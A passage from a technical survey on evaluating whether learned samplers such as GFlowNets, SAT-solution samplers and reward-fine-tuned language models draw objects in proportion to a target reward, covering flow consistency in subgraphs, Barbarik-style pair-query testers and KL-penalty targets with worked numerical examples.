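The sampler in the second row has a total variation distance (TV) of 0.75, but both of its correlations are perfect. As the section on rewards noted, a rank correlation can't show that a sampler has learned the wrong power of the reward. The ordinary correlation of the logs can't either, because a power only multiplies log R by a constant. The slope should therefore always be reported with the correlation. In the molecule experiment of Bengio and colleagues, the slope was 0.58 and the correlation was 0.69.

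Sampler B passes both checks. Its points form two parallel lines, one for each mode, separated by log 2, or 0.69. Log R has a standard deviation of 3.6 across draws from the target, so the gap hardly affects the correlation. This fault is even harder to detect from the correlation when the reference set covers a wider range of rewards.

A sampler can also be designed in a way that ranks objects correctly but gives them the wrong probabilities. In *Order-Preserving GFlowNets*, Chen and Mauch (2023) train a network using only comparisons of which object is better. They prove that when all rewards differ, the learned reward rises by a constant factor from each object to the next better one, and that further training increases this factor. Suppose three objects have rewards of 98, 99 and 100, and the factor has reached 10. The sampler then returns the best object 90% of the time instead of the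 correct 34%, even though the rank correlation is perfect. This suits Chen and Mauch's goal of finding the best objects, and they judge the method only by whether it finds them.

A sampler with a high rank correlation over a whole reference set may still rank the highest-reward objects poorly. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, trained GFlowNets on graphs of up to seven nodes in two colors. There are only 72,296 states, so they could calculate every q(x) exactly. In one task, the reward depended on the number of nodes of each color. The rank correlation was 0.95 or 0.96 on graphs held out of training, but only between 0.24 and 0.37 on the 100 best of these graphs. Tied rewards probably explain part of this drop, since a network trained directly to predict the reward reached only 0.44 on the same 100. But the seven best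 graphs should have had an average rank of 3 (counting from zero), and the GFlowNets gave them average ranks between 26 and 63. Atanackovic and Bengio add that a ranking doesn't measure the total probability that the sampler gives to unseen graphs.

They also found that a network can estimate the reward reasonably well even when its sampling probabilities are poor. This happened in the harder tasks when they trained the network on graphs that the sampler hadn't generated. Accurate reward estimates therefore don't show that q(x) is correct.

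### Flow consistency in subgraphs

Da Silva and colleagues proposed a measure that compares probabilities instead of ranks. For a set S of β objects, let q(S) and R(S) be the sums of q and R over the set. Dividing by these sums gives two proper distributions on S, and Z cancels:

error(S) = half the sum over S of |q(x)/q(S) − R(x)/R(S)|.

For a small set of objects S, error(S) is the total variation distance (TV) between the sampler and the target after restricting both to S. Flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS) is the average of error(S) over randomly chosen sets.

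The smallest useful set has two objects. In the worked example, these could be the string of thirty zeros, with a score of 2, and the string of thirty ones, with a score of 1. The target gives them probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 within the pair. Sampler B gives them 1/2 each, an error of 1/6. Sampler C gives almost all of the probability to the string of zeros, an error of 1/3. Here the errors equal the samplers' true TVs, because the two strings have the same two-to-one ratio as the modes they belong to. Most pairs are less informative. If we replace the string of thirty ones with a string that has only 27 ones and a score of 0.001, both B and the target give almost all of the probability to the string of zeros, and B's error falls to 0.0005.

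Da Silva and colleagues proved that if every set of β objects has a positive chance of selection, FCS is zero only when the sampler is correct. If FCS is zero, the error is zero on every set. Any two objects appear together in some set, so their ratio q(x)/q(y) must equal R(x)/R(y). The importance weight R(x)/q(x) is therefore the same for every object, which means the sampler is correct. FCS compares only the ratios within pairs when β = 2, and it equals the TV when β is the number of objects in the space.

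For sets in between, a positive error proves that the sampler is wrong, provided that q(x) is exact. It also gives a lower limit on the size of the fault:

TV(q, π) ≥ q(S) · error(S).

To see this, suppose first that q(S) is at least π(S). Dividing π by q(S) instead of π(S) cannot make the result larger, so the surplus of q over π inside S, divided by q(S), is at least error(S). That surplus is at most TV, so TV is at least q(S) × error(S). If π(S) is larger, the same argument with q and π exchanged gives an even higher limit. For B and the pair above, q(S) is 0.057 and the limit is 0.01. If S contains all 9,052 strings with at most three ones or at most three zeros, q(S) is 0.71 and the limit is 0.12, not far below the true TV of 0.17. On a space of 10^16 molecules, any set small enough to test would have a tiny q(S), so the limit would be close to zero.

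### Experiments with FCS

Da Silva and colleagues compared FCS with the exact TV on two tasks, generating sets and generating sequences. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS was up to a thousand times faster to calculate.

These results are good for tracking the progress of training, but the targets were easy in that they had no isolated modes for a sampler to lose. In the set task, log R is a sum of random values, one for each item in the set. In the sequence task, it is a sum over positions. A sampler can therefore increase either reward by improving one item or position at a time. The correlations show that FCS follows the TV when errors are spread over the whole space, but they are weak evidence of how it would behave for a sampler like C.

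A GFlowNet normally receives its reward only when an object is complete. The main case study covers two methods that give it more frequent feedback. An FL-GFlowNet divides log R among the steps of the trajectory using a hand-written score for unfinished objects, while an LED-GFlowNet learns how to divide it. In both, the network learns a residual flow F̃(s), the part of the flow that the steps' shares don't account for. Once an object is finished, the shares should account for all of log R, so F̃(x) must be fixed at 1.

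If the program leaves F̃(x) free, the training loss no longer determines the distribution. Da Silva and colleagues multiplied the balance conditions along a trajectory, summed over all trajectories that end in x, and found that a loss of zero implies

q(x) proportional to R(x) · F̃(x).

Any positive F̃ is possible. If F̃ equaled R, the sampler would draw in proportion to R², as in the second row of the first table. The researchers had reason to think that published experiments contained this mistake. The LED paper's main author confirmed to them that its code for the set task contained the mistake, and said that the code came from the earlier FL work and that the other experiments were correct.

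They then trained both methods with F̃(x) left free and compared them with an ordinary GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance. The tasks were to generate sets of 16 items chosen from 32, bags of 8 items drawn from 16 kinds with repeats allowed, and the length-10 DNA strings of the PHO4 task. The table gives the capped mean-reward accuracy.

| Task | LED, free F̃ | FL, free F̃ | Trajectory balance |
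|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Bags | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| PHO4 | 100% | not tested | 97.0% |

The incorrect methods get perfect scores because they favor high rewards too much and the cap hides the excess. They also found more high-reward objects during training, and their 100 best objects had a higher average reward. Of the measures compared, only FCS ranked trajectory balance first. This is convincing evidence that the usual summaries don't measure whether sampling is correct. FCS is well suited to detecting this fault because the fault distorts ratios between ordinary objects everywhere.

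### What the guarantee is worth

Besides the theorem about a value of zero, da Silva and colleagues give a bound for imperfect samplers. It assumes that the tester selects each set with a probability proportional to q(S). Let N be the number of objects in the space. Then

|TV − FCS| ≤ (N/2β) · (the largest value of |q(S) − π(S)| over all sets of β objects).

In practice the tester averages over only m sets. A second version of the bound adds √(2·log(1/δ)/m) to the upper limit on TV and holds with probability 1 − δ. With 32 sets, the number used in the case study, and 95% confidence, the added term alone is 0.43.

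The factor N/2β is a bigger problem. For 30-bit strings and sets of 128, it is about 4.2 million. The set with the largest discrepancy consists of the 128 most likely strings of one mode, and its probability is off by 0.047 under B and 0.095 under C. The bound therefore places TV within about 200,000 of FCS for B and within about 400,000 for C, which is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1. To bring the term below 1, the probability of every set of 128 strings would have to be correct to within 0.00000024.

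A larger computer or a better sampler wouldn't help, because the term is at least as large as TV whenever a set contains at most a third of the space. q gives too much probability to some objects and too little to others. One of these two groups contains at most half of all N objects, and its errors add up to TV. If that group has at least β members, the β members with the largest errors account for at least a fraction 2β/N of the total, so multiplying their share by N/(2β) gives at least TV. (If it has fewer, adding the least affected objects from outside the group leads to the same conclusion.) The upper bound on TV is correct, but it would still hold if we replaced FCS with zero, so it can't show that a low FCS means a small error.

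The selection rule is also a problem, because selecting sets in proportion to q(S) amounts to taking one draw from the sampler and filling the rest of the set with uniformly random objects. In the worked example, the random strings have around 15 ones and almost no probability under either distribution. The single draw from the sampler therefore has nearly all of the set's probability under both distributions, and the error is close to zero. With sets of 128, FCS is below 0.01 for both B and C.

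Only the theorem about zero is left, and it requires FCS to be exactly zero on every possible set. A tester checks only a few dozen sets, so whether FCS finds a fault depends on which sets those are.

### Choosing the sets

The implementation by da Silva and colleagues generates a batch of trajectories with a fixed policy and treats the finished objects as one set. Batches in the case study had up to 128 trajectories. If the policy is the sampler itself, any mode the sampler has lost will also be missing from the sets. The table shows FCS in the worked example for sets of 128 draws with repeats removed.

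| Where the sets come from | Sampler B | Sampler C |
|---|---|---|
| The sampler's own draws | 0.16 | 10^−21 |
| Exact draws from the target | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 64 draws from each mode | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| One draw from the sampler, the rest uniform | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| True TV | 0.17 | 0.33 |

C's own draws satisfy the theorem's condition, since C gives every string some probability. Its FCS is indeed positive, at about 10^−21. Any set with a fair number of strings from both modes reveals both samplers' mismatch with the target. The set doesn't have to follow the target's proportions, because FCS compares only the probabilities of the strings in it.

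FCS computed on a sampler's own draws can miss an undersampled mode even if the sampler occasionally visits it. The sampler from the discussion of mode counts draws from the second mode one time in a thousand instead of one in three. Only 12% of its batches contain any string from that mode, and that single string is usually not among the mode's best, so it has little weight next to the many good strings from the first mode. As a result, FCS is about 0.001, although the sampler's TV is 0.33.

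The sets should come from a source other than the sampler under test, such as long MCMC runs, samplers trained by other methods or databases of known objects. Each set should mix objects that have comparable scores but come from different regions. Such sets are far easier to obtain than exact draws because the tester doesn't need to know how much probability the target assigns to each region. But they can reveal a missing mode only if they include objects from it, so someone must already have found that mode.

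Ready-made test sets may be unbalanced in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues trained their predictor of binding strength on 300,000 molecules, 80% from random trajectories and 20% from earlier runs of reinforcement learning. A test set with that composition consists mostly of mediocre molecules. It can show whether the sampler gives them too much probability, which Shen and colleagues consider the main fault in practice, but it contains few of the molecules that a user wants.

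A random test set can be a weak test of generalization, because similar objects often share most of their structure and a network may have been trained on close relatives of every object in the set. Atanackovic and Bengio instead removed whole families from the training data, each consisting of a graph with at least six nodes and every graph that can be built from it. About 35 such families made up a tenth of the space. Starting from five-node graphs would have produced families of about 4,700 graphs each, so two or three would have filled the test set and left it with little variety.

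*Signal from Structure* (Larouche and Durand, 2026) used FCS on a space far too large to enumerate. The objects were sets of up to 15 vertices from a 1,000-vertex graph, which has about 7·10^32 sets of exactly 15. A set's reward was the share of the graph's vertices that neighbor those in the set. The paper proposed a training method that infers upper limits on the rewards of sets it hasn't evaluated. The basic version generally lowered FCS fastest. A variant that concentrated on promising sets found sets with higher rewards but matched the distribution less well. The training loss fell for all methods, even when FCS didn't.

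Those comparisons are plausible, but the space is too large to check them against the TV. On graphs where every vertex has the same number of neighbors, nearly all methods had similar FCS values. Larouche and Durand explain that the target on these graphs is almost uniform, and so is the distribution of an untrained network. A low FCS can therefore be due to the target rather than to training.

Estimating q(x) adds its own error. A set of 15 vertices has 15!, or about 1.3 trillion, possible orders, so q(x) is estimated from a sample of backward trajectories. The listed settings are 128 forward trajectories, 8 backward trajectories and 25 repeats. If that means 8 backward trajectories for each of 128 objects, a full calculation takes 25,600 backward trajectories and 3,200 evaluations of R, which takes little compute. But noisy estimates make every sampler look worse. If the objects in a set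 have about equal scores and each estimate of q(x) is off by 30%, even a perfect sampler gets an FCS of about 0.12. A tester can measure how much of the result is noise by repeating the calculation on the same sets with more backward trajectories.

### Inspecting regions instead of averages

One number for the whole space doesn't show where a sampler fails. *GFlowState* (Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool that compares sampler and target by region. The tool places objects on a two-dimensional map, groups them into hexagonal cells, and can color each cell by the correlation between sampling probability and reward. If the user supplies a reference set, it also shows where the sampler produces too few or too many objects relative to that set. Holeczek and colleagues recommend a reference set that covers the full range of rewards, not just the best objects.

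In one case study, a GFlowNet trained on a 20 × 20 grid with four modes sampled only the nearest mode until about iteration 4,500. It then found a second mode, and it found the other two after about iteration 5,000. In another case study, four researchers examined a model that generated crystals of platinum and palladium, with density as the reward. The model found its best crystal early, when the map still showed large unexplored areas. Judging by a chart of top rewards alone, the researchers would have thought training was nearly finished.

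The two displays miss different errors. Within either mode of the worked example, sampler B's probabilities are exactly proportional to the rewards, so every cell that lies inside one mode shows a perfect correlation. B gets the ratio between cells wrong, which a correlation within a cell cannot detect. Sampler C would show a correlation of −1 in the second mode, because it makes the best strings there the least likely, but only if the reference set included those strings. The coverage display compares counts between cells, so it could reveal B's error if the reference set followed the target distribution. In both case studies, the reference set spanned the whole space instead. A correct sampler should then visit high-reward cells more often than the reference set does, so a mismatch in the display does not prove an error.

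FCS could serve the same purpose if each set contained objects from two regions, which would show which ratios are wrong. Neither da Silva and colleagues nor Larouche and Durand report such a breakdown.

Da Silva and colleagues also name two untested areas, molecule generation and natural language. Molecules are harder for FCS because many generation paths lead to each one and nobody knows all the modes. For text generated from left to right, q(x) can be computed exactly, but a tester still has to find good passages that the model almost never generates.

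## Conditional queries to the sampler

Flow consistency in subgraphs requires the sampler's probability q(x) for each object, which some samplers don't provide even approximately. The main examples are programs that engineers use to generate hardware and software test cases by drawing random solutions of a logical formula. These programs use so many search heuristics that nobody can calculate q(x). But if the tester can restrict such a program to two chosen objects x and y, the tester can estimate q(x)/q(y) by counting how often the program returns each one. The estimate should match R(x)/R(y), which doesn't depend on Z.

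### Why two objects are enough

In the earlier example, the target is uniform over N objects, but the faulty sampler draws from only a random half of them. With ordinary samples, the tester has to wait for repeats, which takes about √N draws. With conditional queries, the tester draws x from the sampler and y from the uniform distribution. Half the time, y is an object the sampler never produces, so the sampler restricted to {x, y} always returns x. A correct sampler would return x half the time, and would return it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. A few pairs with ten draws each therefore expose the fault, whatever N is.

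Drawing x from the sampler and y from the target limits how rare an informative pair can be. If the total variation distance (TV) is d, the sampler gives at least d of its probability to objects that it produces too often, and the target gives at least d to objects that the sampler produces too rarely. So the probability that x is too common and y is too rare is at least d². With two uniform draws, informative pairs could be much rarer. If the sampler put all its probability on a thousand objects out of 2^90, the draws would almost never include one of them.

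The number of draws doesn't depend on N for a uniform target, but it grows slowly for arbitrary targets over n-bit strings. *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (Blanca, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites a test that needs about √n/ε² pair queries to detect a total variation distance of ε, and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithmic factors.

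### Barbarik and uniform targets

Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, implemented this idea in a program called Barbarik. The samplers it tests have no command to restrict them to two solutions, so Barbarik rewrites the formula. It adds the condition that a solution must equal x or y, along with new variables whose constraints allow as many settings for x as for y. The new formula has many solutions, half containing x and half containing y. Barbarik runs the sampler on it, ignores the new variables, and rejects the sampler if the frequency of x is too far from one half. The extra variables keep the new formula similar in structure to the original, so that a bad sampler can't pass just because a formula with two solutions is easy.

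A sampler's faults may be large but affect few objects, or slight but widespread, so Barbarik runs several series of rounds, ranging from a few pairs with many draws each to many pairs with fewer draws each.

Chakraborty and Meel tested three samplers on 101 formulas with up to about 2^90 solutions. On every formula, Barbarik accepted UniGen2, which has a mathematical guarantee of near-uniformity, and rejected Quicksampler and SearchTreeSampler, which have weaker guarantees. An earlier study using standard statistical tests had not distinguished the three. Each rejection took about 250 draws because Barbarik stops at the first bad pair. Acceptance took 1,729,750 draws because it requires completing every round.

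### Barbarik2 and weighted targets

Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended the method to targets with unequal scores. Barbarik2 has two tolerances. It should accept a sampler if every q(x) is within a factor of 1 ± ε of π(x), and reject it if the ℓ1 distance, which is twice the TV, is at least η. Between these limits, either answer is allowed. Each round has four steps:

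1. Draw x from the sampler and y from a trusted sampler of the target. If they are the same object, go on to the next round.
2. Calculate a = R(x)/R(y). A correct sampler restricted to the pair returns x with probability a/(1 + a).
3. Build the restricted formula, in which x and y each have 4,095 solutions, and run the sampler on it.
4. Reject the sampler if x appears too often.

The threshold in the last step depends on ε and η, which were 0.1 and 1.6 in the experiments. A sampler whose probabilities are all within 10% of the target's can raise the ratio q(x)/q(y) to at most 1.1/0.9, or 1.22, times a. The proof shows that if the ℓ1 distance is at least 1.6, each round has at least a 20% chance of producing a pair whose ratio is at least 1.55 times a. Barbarik2 sets its threshold halfway between the frequencies of x that these two ratios imply. It accepts the sampler after 14 rounds without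 a rejection.

In the worked example, a third of the rounds are informative for either faulty sampler. Sampler B gives the second mode too much weight, so the informative pairs have x in the second mode (probability 1/2) and y in the first (probability 2/3). Sampler C always draws x from the first mode, so the informative pairs are those with y in the second (probability 1/3). The table shows the results when x and y are the best strings of their modes.

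| | Sampler B | Sampler C |
|---|---|---|
| x, from the sampler | thirty ones | thirty zeros |
| y, from the target | thirty zeros | thirty ones |
| Correct frequency of x | 33% | 67% |
| Threshold for rejection | 41% | 73% |
| Actual frequency of x | 50% | 100% |
| Draws set by Barbarik2's formula | 4,500 | 12,000 |

The probability that 14 rounds include no informative pair is (2/3)^14, or 0.3%, so Barbarik2 would almost certainly reject both samplers. However, its guarantee of rejection doesn't cover them, because it starts at an ℓ1 distance of 1.6 from the target (the maximum is 2), while B's distance is 0.33 and C's is 0.67. The guarantee has to hold for the worst possible fault, and these two happen to be easy to detect with pair queries. A sampler that returns junk in 5% of draws would pass about half the time, because 14 draws from it often contain no junk.

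Meel and colleagues used 72 published formulas with weighted solutions. The samplers were weighted versions of the earlier ones, with a "w" added to their names.

| | Formulas the sampler could handle | Accepted | Rejected | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wUniGen | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| wQuicksampler | 72 | 4 | 68 | 0 |
| wSTS (SearchTreeSampler) | 72 | 7 | 62 | 3 |

The rejections are informative because these samplers violated the 10% tolerance on the restricted formulas. The acceptances are weaker evidence because they are compatible with a total variation distance of up to 0.8. This applies to the 11 accepted results for wQuicksampler and wSTS and to the 35 for wUniGen, although wUniGen also has a mathematical guarantee.

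### The cost of unequal scores

Measuring a frequency close to 0% or 100% precisely enough takes many draws. If x has a thousand times the score of y, a correct sampler returns y about once in a thousand draws, and Barbarik2 has to tell that rate apart from a slightly lower one. Its formula then sets more than a billion draws for this single pair. The general bound on the number of draws is, up to logarithmic factors,

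tilt²/(η(η − 6ε)³),

where the tilt is the largest ratio between the scores of any two objects. The size of the space doesn't appear in the bound, but the tilt can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In the worked example it is 2 divided by 3·10^−15, or about 7·10^14, and its square is about 4·10^29.

Actual runs used far fewer draws than this bound, because two objects drawn from good samplers rarely have such different scores. One benchmark with a tilt of 3,549 had a bound of 4·10^11 draws, but Barbarik2 accepted wUniGen on it after 82,312. In the worked example, however, each additional wrong bit divides a string's score by 10, so the scores of even two typical strings can differ by a factor of a thousand. Accepting a correct sampler would take over a billion draws in about four runs out of five.

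*On Scalable Testing of Samplers* introduces Barbarik3, a tester that avoids such pairs. It sorts objects into buckets so that the target probabilities within a bucket differ by less than a factor of two. It first checks whether the sampler's draws fall into the buckets in the right proportions, then makes pair queries only within a bucket. The number of draws it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of variables and doesn't depend on the tilt. On 87 real-world formulas, with limits of 10^8 draws and 16 hours, Barbarik3 returned a result on wSTS for all of them and Barbarik2 for only 16. For one formula with seven variables, Barbarik2 accepted wSTS after 24 million draws and Barbarik3 rejected it after 30,000. Both answers are allowed if the sampler's error lies between the two tolerances.

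In the worked example, the first stage would reject both B and C after about 75,000 draws, because the two modes have different scores and so fall into different buckets. If the modes had equal heights, C would pass the first stage, as it would any test based only on rewards. The second stage would reject it, because half of the pairs would contain one string from each mode.

As published, Barbarik3 needs the normalized probability π(x) to assign buckets. This seems avoidable, since a tester could define the buckets by R(x) and use the trusted sampler's draws to decide which low scores to ignore.

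### The trusted sampler

All three testers need draws from the target. Barbarik2 gets them from WAPS, a program that converts the formula into a form that allows exact sampling. Meel and colleagues explain that testing another sampler is still worthwhile because the exact one is usually slow, and a faster sampler is useful once it has passed. Most learned samplers have no exact counterpart. However, Barbarik2 needs only one trusted draw per round, 14 in total, and simulated data can supply one exact posterior draw per dataset.

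Zeyen and colleagues object that Barbarik's results are unreliable if the trusted sampler is not itself uniform. This concern is realistic because SPUR, the trusted sampler Chakraborty and Meel used, failed at least one of Zeyen and colleagues' tests.

The objection applies only to acceptances. A correct sampler returns x with probability a/(1 + a) for any pair, wherever y came from, so a poor source of y doesn't cause false rejections. Someone testing a learned sampler could therefore take y from a database or a long MCMC run and still rely on a rejection. A poor source does make faults harder to find. If the trusted sampler had also lost the second mode, every pair would lie within the first mode and C would pass.

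### Whether the sampler behaves the same when restricted

Barbarik observes the sampler's conditional distribution only indirectly, by running the sampler on a different, restricted formula. Subquery consistency is the assumption that the sampler returns x and y on the restricted formula in the same ratio, q(x)/q(y), as on the original. The guarantee of rejection needs this assumption, but the guarantee of acceptance doesn't, since a sampler that is accurate on every formula is also accurate on the restricted one. Meel and colleagues know of no way to test the assumption and regard their rejections as weak evidence for it.

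The assumption may not hold for CMSGen, a sampler whose developers adjusted the settings of a program that solves logical formulas until Barbarik accepted its output. In *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers*, Soos, Golia and colleagues (2022) suspected that CMSGen was still not uniform, because it restarts its search after every 100 dead ends, which should favor solutions that are easy to find. Their tester, ScalBarbarik, attaches a hard puzzle to one of the two objects and an easy puzzle to the other. Both puzzles have the same number of solutions, so a uniform sampler would still return each object half the time. The hard puzzle is to find an input that gives a specified output of SHA-1, a cryptographic function, and using more rounds of SHA-1 makes it harder.

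The table shows how many of 50 formulas each sampler passed, including versions of CMSGen that restart less often.

| Rounds of SHA-1 | CMSGen, restart after 100 | After 300 | After 500 | UniGen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 41 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| 15 | 0 | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 50 |
| 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

With 10 rounds, the standard CMSGen had passed all 50. The puzzle has no effect on how CMSGen samples the original formula, so a subquery-consistent sampler would give about the same results in every row. CMSGen therefore violates the assumption for at least some of these restrictions. Its rejections show that it samples the restricted formulas unevenly, but not how large its error is on the original ones. Zeyen and colleagues tested CMSGen on unrestricted formulas and also found that it wasn't uniform, so rejecting it was correct in this case.

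The assumption hardly makes sense for a typical GFlowNet, which has learned one target and has no input for a restricted problem. A tester could train a new network on the two objects, but it would probably learn their ratio correctly even if the original network had lost one of them. The tester could instead draw from the original network and keep only the draws that equal x or y. For sampler B, one draw in 17 is usable if x and y are the best strings of the two modes, and one in 17,000 if they are typical strings with three wrong bits each. On a space of 10^16 molecules, practically no draws would be usable.

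### Fixing one variable at a time

A more natural restriction fixes some of an object's variables and lets the sampler fill in the rest. *Monotonicity Testing of High-Dimensional Distributions with Subcube Conditioning* (2025) notes that sampling software can often support such queries. A sampler is self-reducible if, after the tester fixes the first few bits, it generates the remaining bits from its own distribution conditioned on those bits.

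*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses this property to estimate q(x). Its program, CubeProbeEst, draws a string x from the sampler. For each position i, it then fixes the first i − 1 bits to match x and samples repeatedly to estimate how often bit i agrees with x. The product of the n estimated probabilities is an estimate of q(x). Averaging max(0, 1 − π(x)/q(x)) over many such strings gives an estimate of the TV, by the identity from the first section. To estimate the TV to within ζ, the program needs about n²/ζ⁴ draws, up to logarithmic factors. Unlike Barbarik, it reports the size of the sampler's error.

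The experiments concerned linear extensions, which are complete orderings of items that respect given constraints, such as "a comes before b". Each bit records the order of one pair, so fixing a bit adds a constraint. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built three samplers on top of Quicksampler, SearchTreeSampler and CMSGen. Across 90 problems, the version based on SearchTreeSampler was closest to uniform in 69, and the one based on Quicksampler was furthest away in 48. Barbarik had rejected SearchTreeSampler on every formula, so a sampler's performance probably depends heavily on the problem.

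The published estimates, for examples with 11 to 41 free bits, took between 3.4 million and 48 million draws and still had an error margin of 0.3. The highest estimate was 0.33, which shows only that the TV was probably between 0.03 and 0.63.

Testing a neural sampler that generates its output from left to right does not require most of these draws, because the sampler already calculates the probability of each next symbol. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) explains that, for language models, these probabilities give the exact distribution over completions of any prefix. The sampler is therefore self-reducible, and q(x) is known exactly. By a standard bound on averages, 13 draws would be enough for the accuracy that CubeProbeEst achieved with millions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) presents a test for language models that uses only independent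 samples, which suits models whose next-symbol probabilities are hidden.

CubeProbeEst is hard to apply to an unnormalized target because it needs π(x), which requires the normalizing constant Z. For linear extensions, Bhattacharyya and colleagues got Z from a program that counts them exactly. *Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) gives a test that never uses π(x) for a whole string. The test draws a string from one of the two distributions and picks a random position. It then estimates each distribution's probability of a one at that position, given the string's earlier bits, and compares the two. It uses about n/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, to distinguish equal distributions from those whose TV distance is above ε. The table gives the next-bit probabilities for the worked example.

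| First bits | Target | Sampler B | Sampler C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 36% | 50% | 9% |
| 0 | 13% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 77% | 83% | 9% |
| 000 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Both faults are obvious at the first bit, because that bit largely determines the mode. But the target's 36% is the total score of all strings that begin with a one, divided by Z. Anyone who could calculate the target's next-bit probabilities after every prefix could multiply them along a string x to get π(x), then divide R(x) by π(x) to get Z. They could also sample from the target exactly, one bit at a time.

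Blanca and colleagues avoid Z by fixing every variable except one. The target's probabilities for the remaining variable depend only on ratios of R, as in a kernel Stein discrepancy. About n/ε of these queries, together with ordinary samples, are enough to detect a KL divergence of ε, up to logarithmic factors. This requires a property of the target called approximate tensorization of entropy:

KL(q||π) ≤ K · (the sum, over positions, of the average KL divergence between the sampler's and the target's distributions for that position, given all the others)

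for every distribution q, with a moderate constant K. If the bits of the target are independent, K is 1. In the worked example, sampler B has almost exactly the right single-bit probabilities except near strings with 15 ones, so K must be at least four million. The test is therefore as blind to mode weights as the Stein discrepancies are. Blanca and colleagues also prove that this isn't just a weakness of their algorithm. For certain Ising models with interactions strong enough to break the property, no efficient test with these queries exists unless randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

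### Samplers with many paths

A tester can also read a GFlowNet's next-step probabilities and start it from any partly built object. When several paths lead to each object, starting it this way gives a different distribution from a conditional query. Suppose a correct sampler of the worked example starts from thirty zeros and switches bits on in any order, with a backward policy that switches them off in random order. Among the strings whose first bit is one, 83% of the probability belongs to the second mode. But when the sampler starts with only the first bit on, it finishes in the second mode 35% of the time.

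Starting from that state selects strings in which the first bit was switched on before all the others, which is much more likely for a string with 3 ones than for one with 27. A tester who treated the draws as conditional samples would therefore reject a correct sampler. Counting each draw k times, where k is the number of ones in the string, removes the bias here. For molecules, the tester would have to divide each draw's weight by the probability that the backward policy, starting from the finished molecule, passes through the chosen fragment. Computing that probability requires another sum over paths.

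If only one path leads to each object, the tester can calculate q(x)/(q(x) + q(y)) for any pair without drawing conditional samples. Barbarik2's comparison then becomes FCS on a set of two objects, one from the sampler and one from an independent source.

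## Language models trained to sample in proportion to reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a tester can calculate q(x) exactly. Developers often fine-tune these models with a reward, such as a learned estimate of how much people will like a response or a check of whether a math answer is correct. The usual method turns the model into a learned sampler for an unnormalized target.

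### The target behind a KL penalty

Training on reward alone pushes a model towards whichever responses score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model p₀, and maximize

J(q) = (the average reward r(x) over draws from q) − β·KL(q||p₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing both terms as one average and rearranging gives

J(q) = β·log Z − β·KL(q||π), where π(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z.

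The score is R(x) = p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β), and Z is the sum of R(x) over every possible response to the prompt. Since log Z doesn't depend on q, the best possible model is π itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) presents this result with p₀ as the prior, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same proof for an agent's whole trajectory. *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs* (2025) points out that a restricted update to the model's parameters may not reach π.

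The worked example fits this pattern. Suppose sampler B is the original model, β is 1, and the reward is log 2 for strings in the first mode and 0 for strings in the second. The reward doubles the first mode's weight relative to the second, which turns B's even odds into the correct two to one. (Z is now 1.5, because p₀ is already a probability.)

| | Average reward | KL from the original model | J | Chance that two draws come from different modes |
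|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sampler | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 44% |
| Sampler B | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 50% |
| Sampler C | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0% |

Sampler C earns the highest reward and sampler B is the most diverse, but neither is the correct sampler. The correct sampler has the highest J, and each sampler's shortfall from the maximum of 0.41 is its KL(q||π). But the maximum is β·log Z, so a developer who doesn't know Z and sees J level off at 0.35 can't tell how far it is from the maximum.

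The penalty also determines how diverse a correct sampler should be. If β were 0.1, the correct odds would be 2^10, or about a thousand to one. Even a perfect sampler would then rarely visit the second mode, so low diversity alone doesn't show that training failed.

### Token sequences and answers

Computing q(x) and p₀(x) takes one pass through each network, and the reward takes one more evaluation, so importance weights take little compute. The tester has no exact samples from the target and doesn't know Z, and both the target and Z differ for each prompt. The tester must also evaluate the distribution that users will sample from. Many evaluations lower the temperature, which favors likely tokens, or discard unlikely tokens, and either setting changes q.

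An exact q(x) also doesn't give the probability of an answer, because a model can reach "42" through many chains of reasoning and the answer's probability is the sum over all of them. The same problem arises with a GFlowNet that has many paths to each object. But if there are only a few possible answers, the tester can estimate their probabilities by counting how often each one appears in the samples.

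*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) uses the chain rule for KL divergence to separate the two levels:

KL over sequences = KL over answers + the average, over answers, of the KL between sequences that give the same answer.

If the "answer" in the worked example is the mode, all of B's error of 0.059 nats is in its distribution over answers. A sampler that writes only thirty zeros or thirty ones, in the correct two-to-one proportion, has no error in its answers, but its distribution over sequences is 2.86 nats from the target. Which error matters depends on whether the user reads only the answer or the whole text.

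### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, estimated the KL divergence in both directions for several training methods. They first bounded log Z by building K texts in parallel. Each step adds one token:

1. Extend every text with a token from some proposal distribution.
2. Give each text the weight (p₀'s probability for the token / the proposal's probability) × (twist of the new text / twist of the old text).
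3. Draw K texts in proportion to these weights, with replacement, so that promising texts multiply and poor ones disappear.

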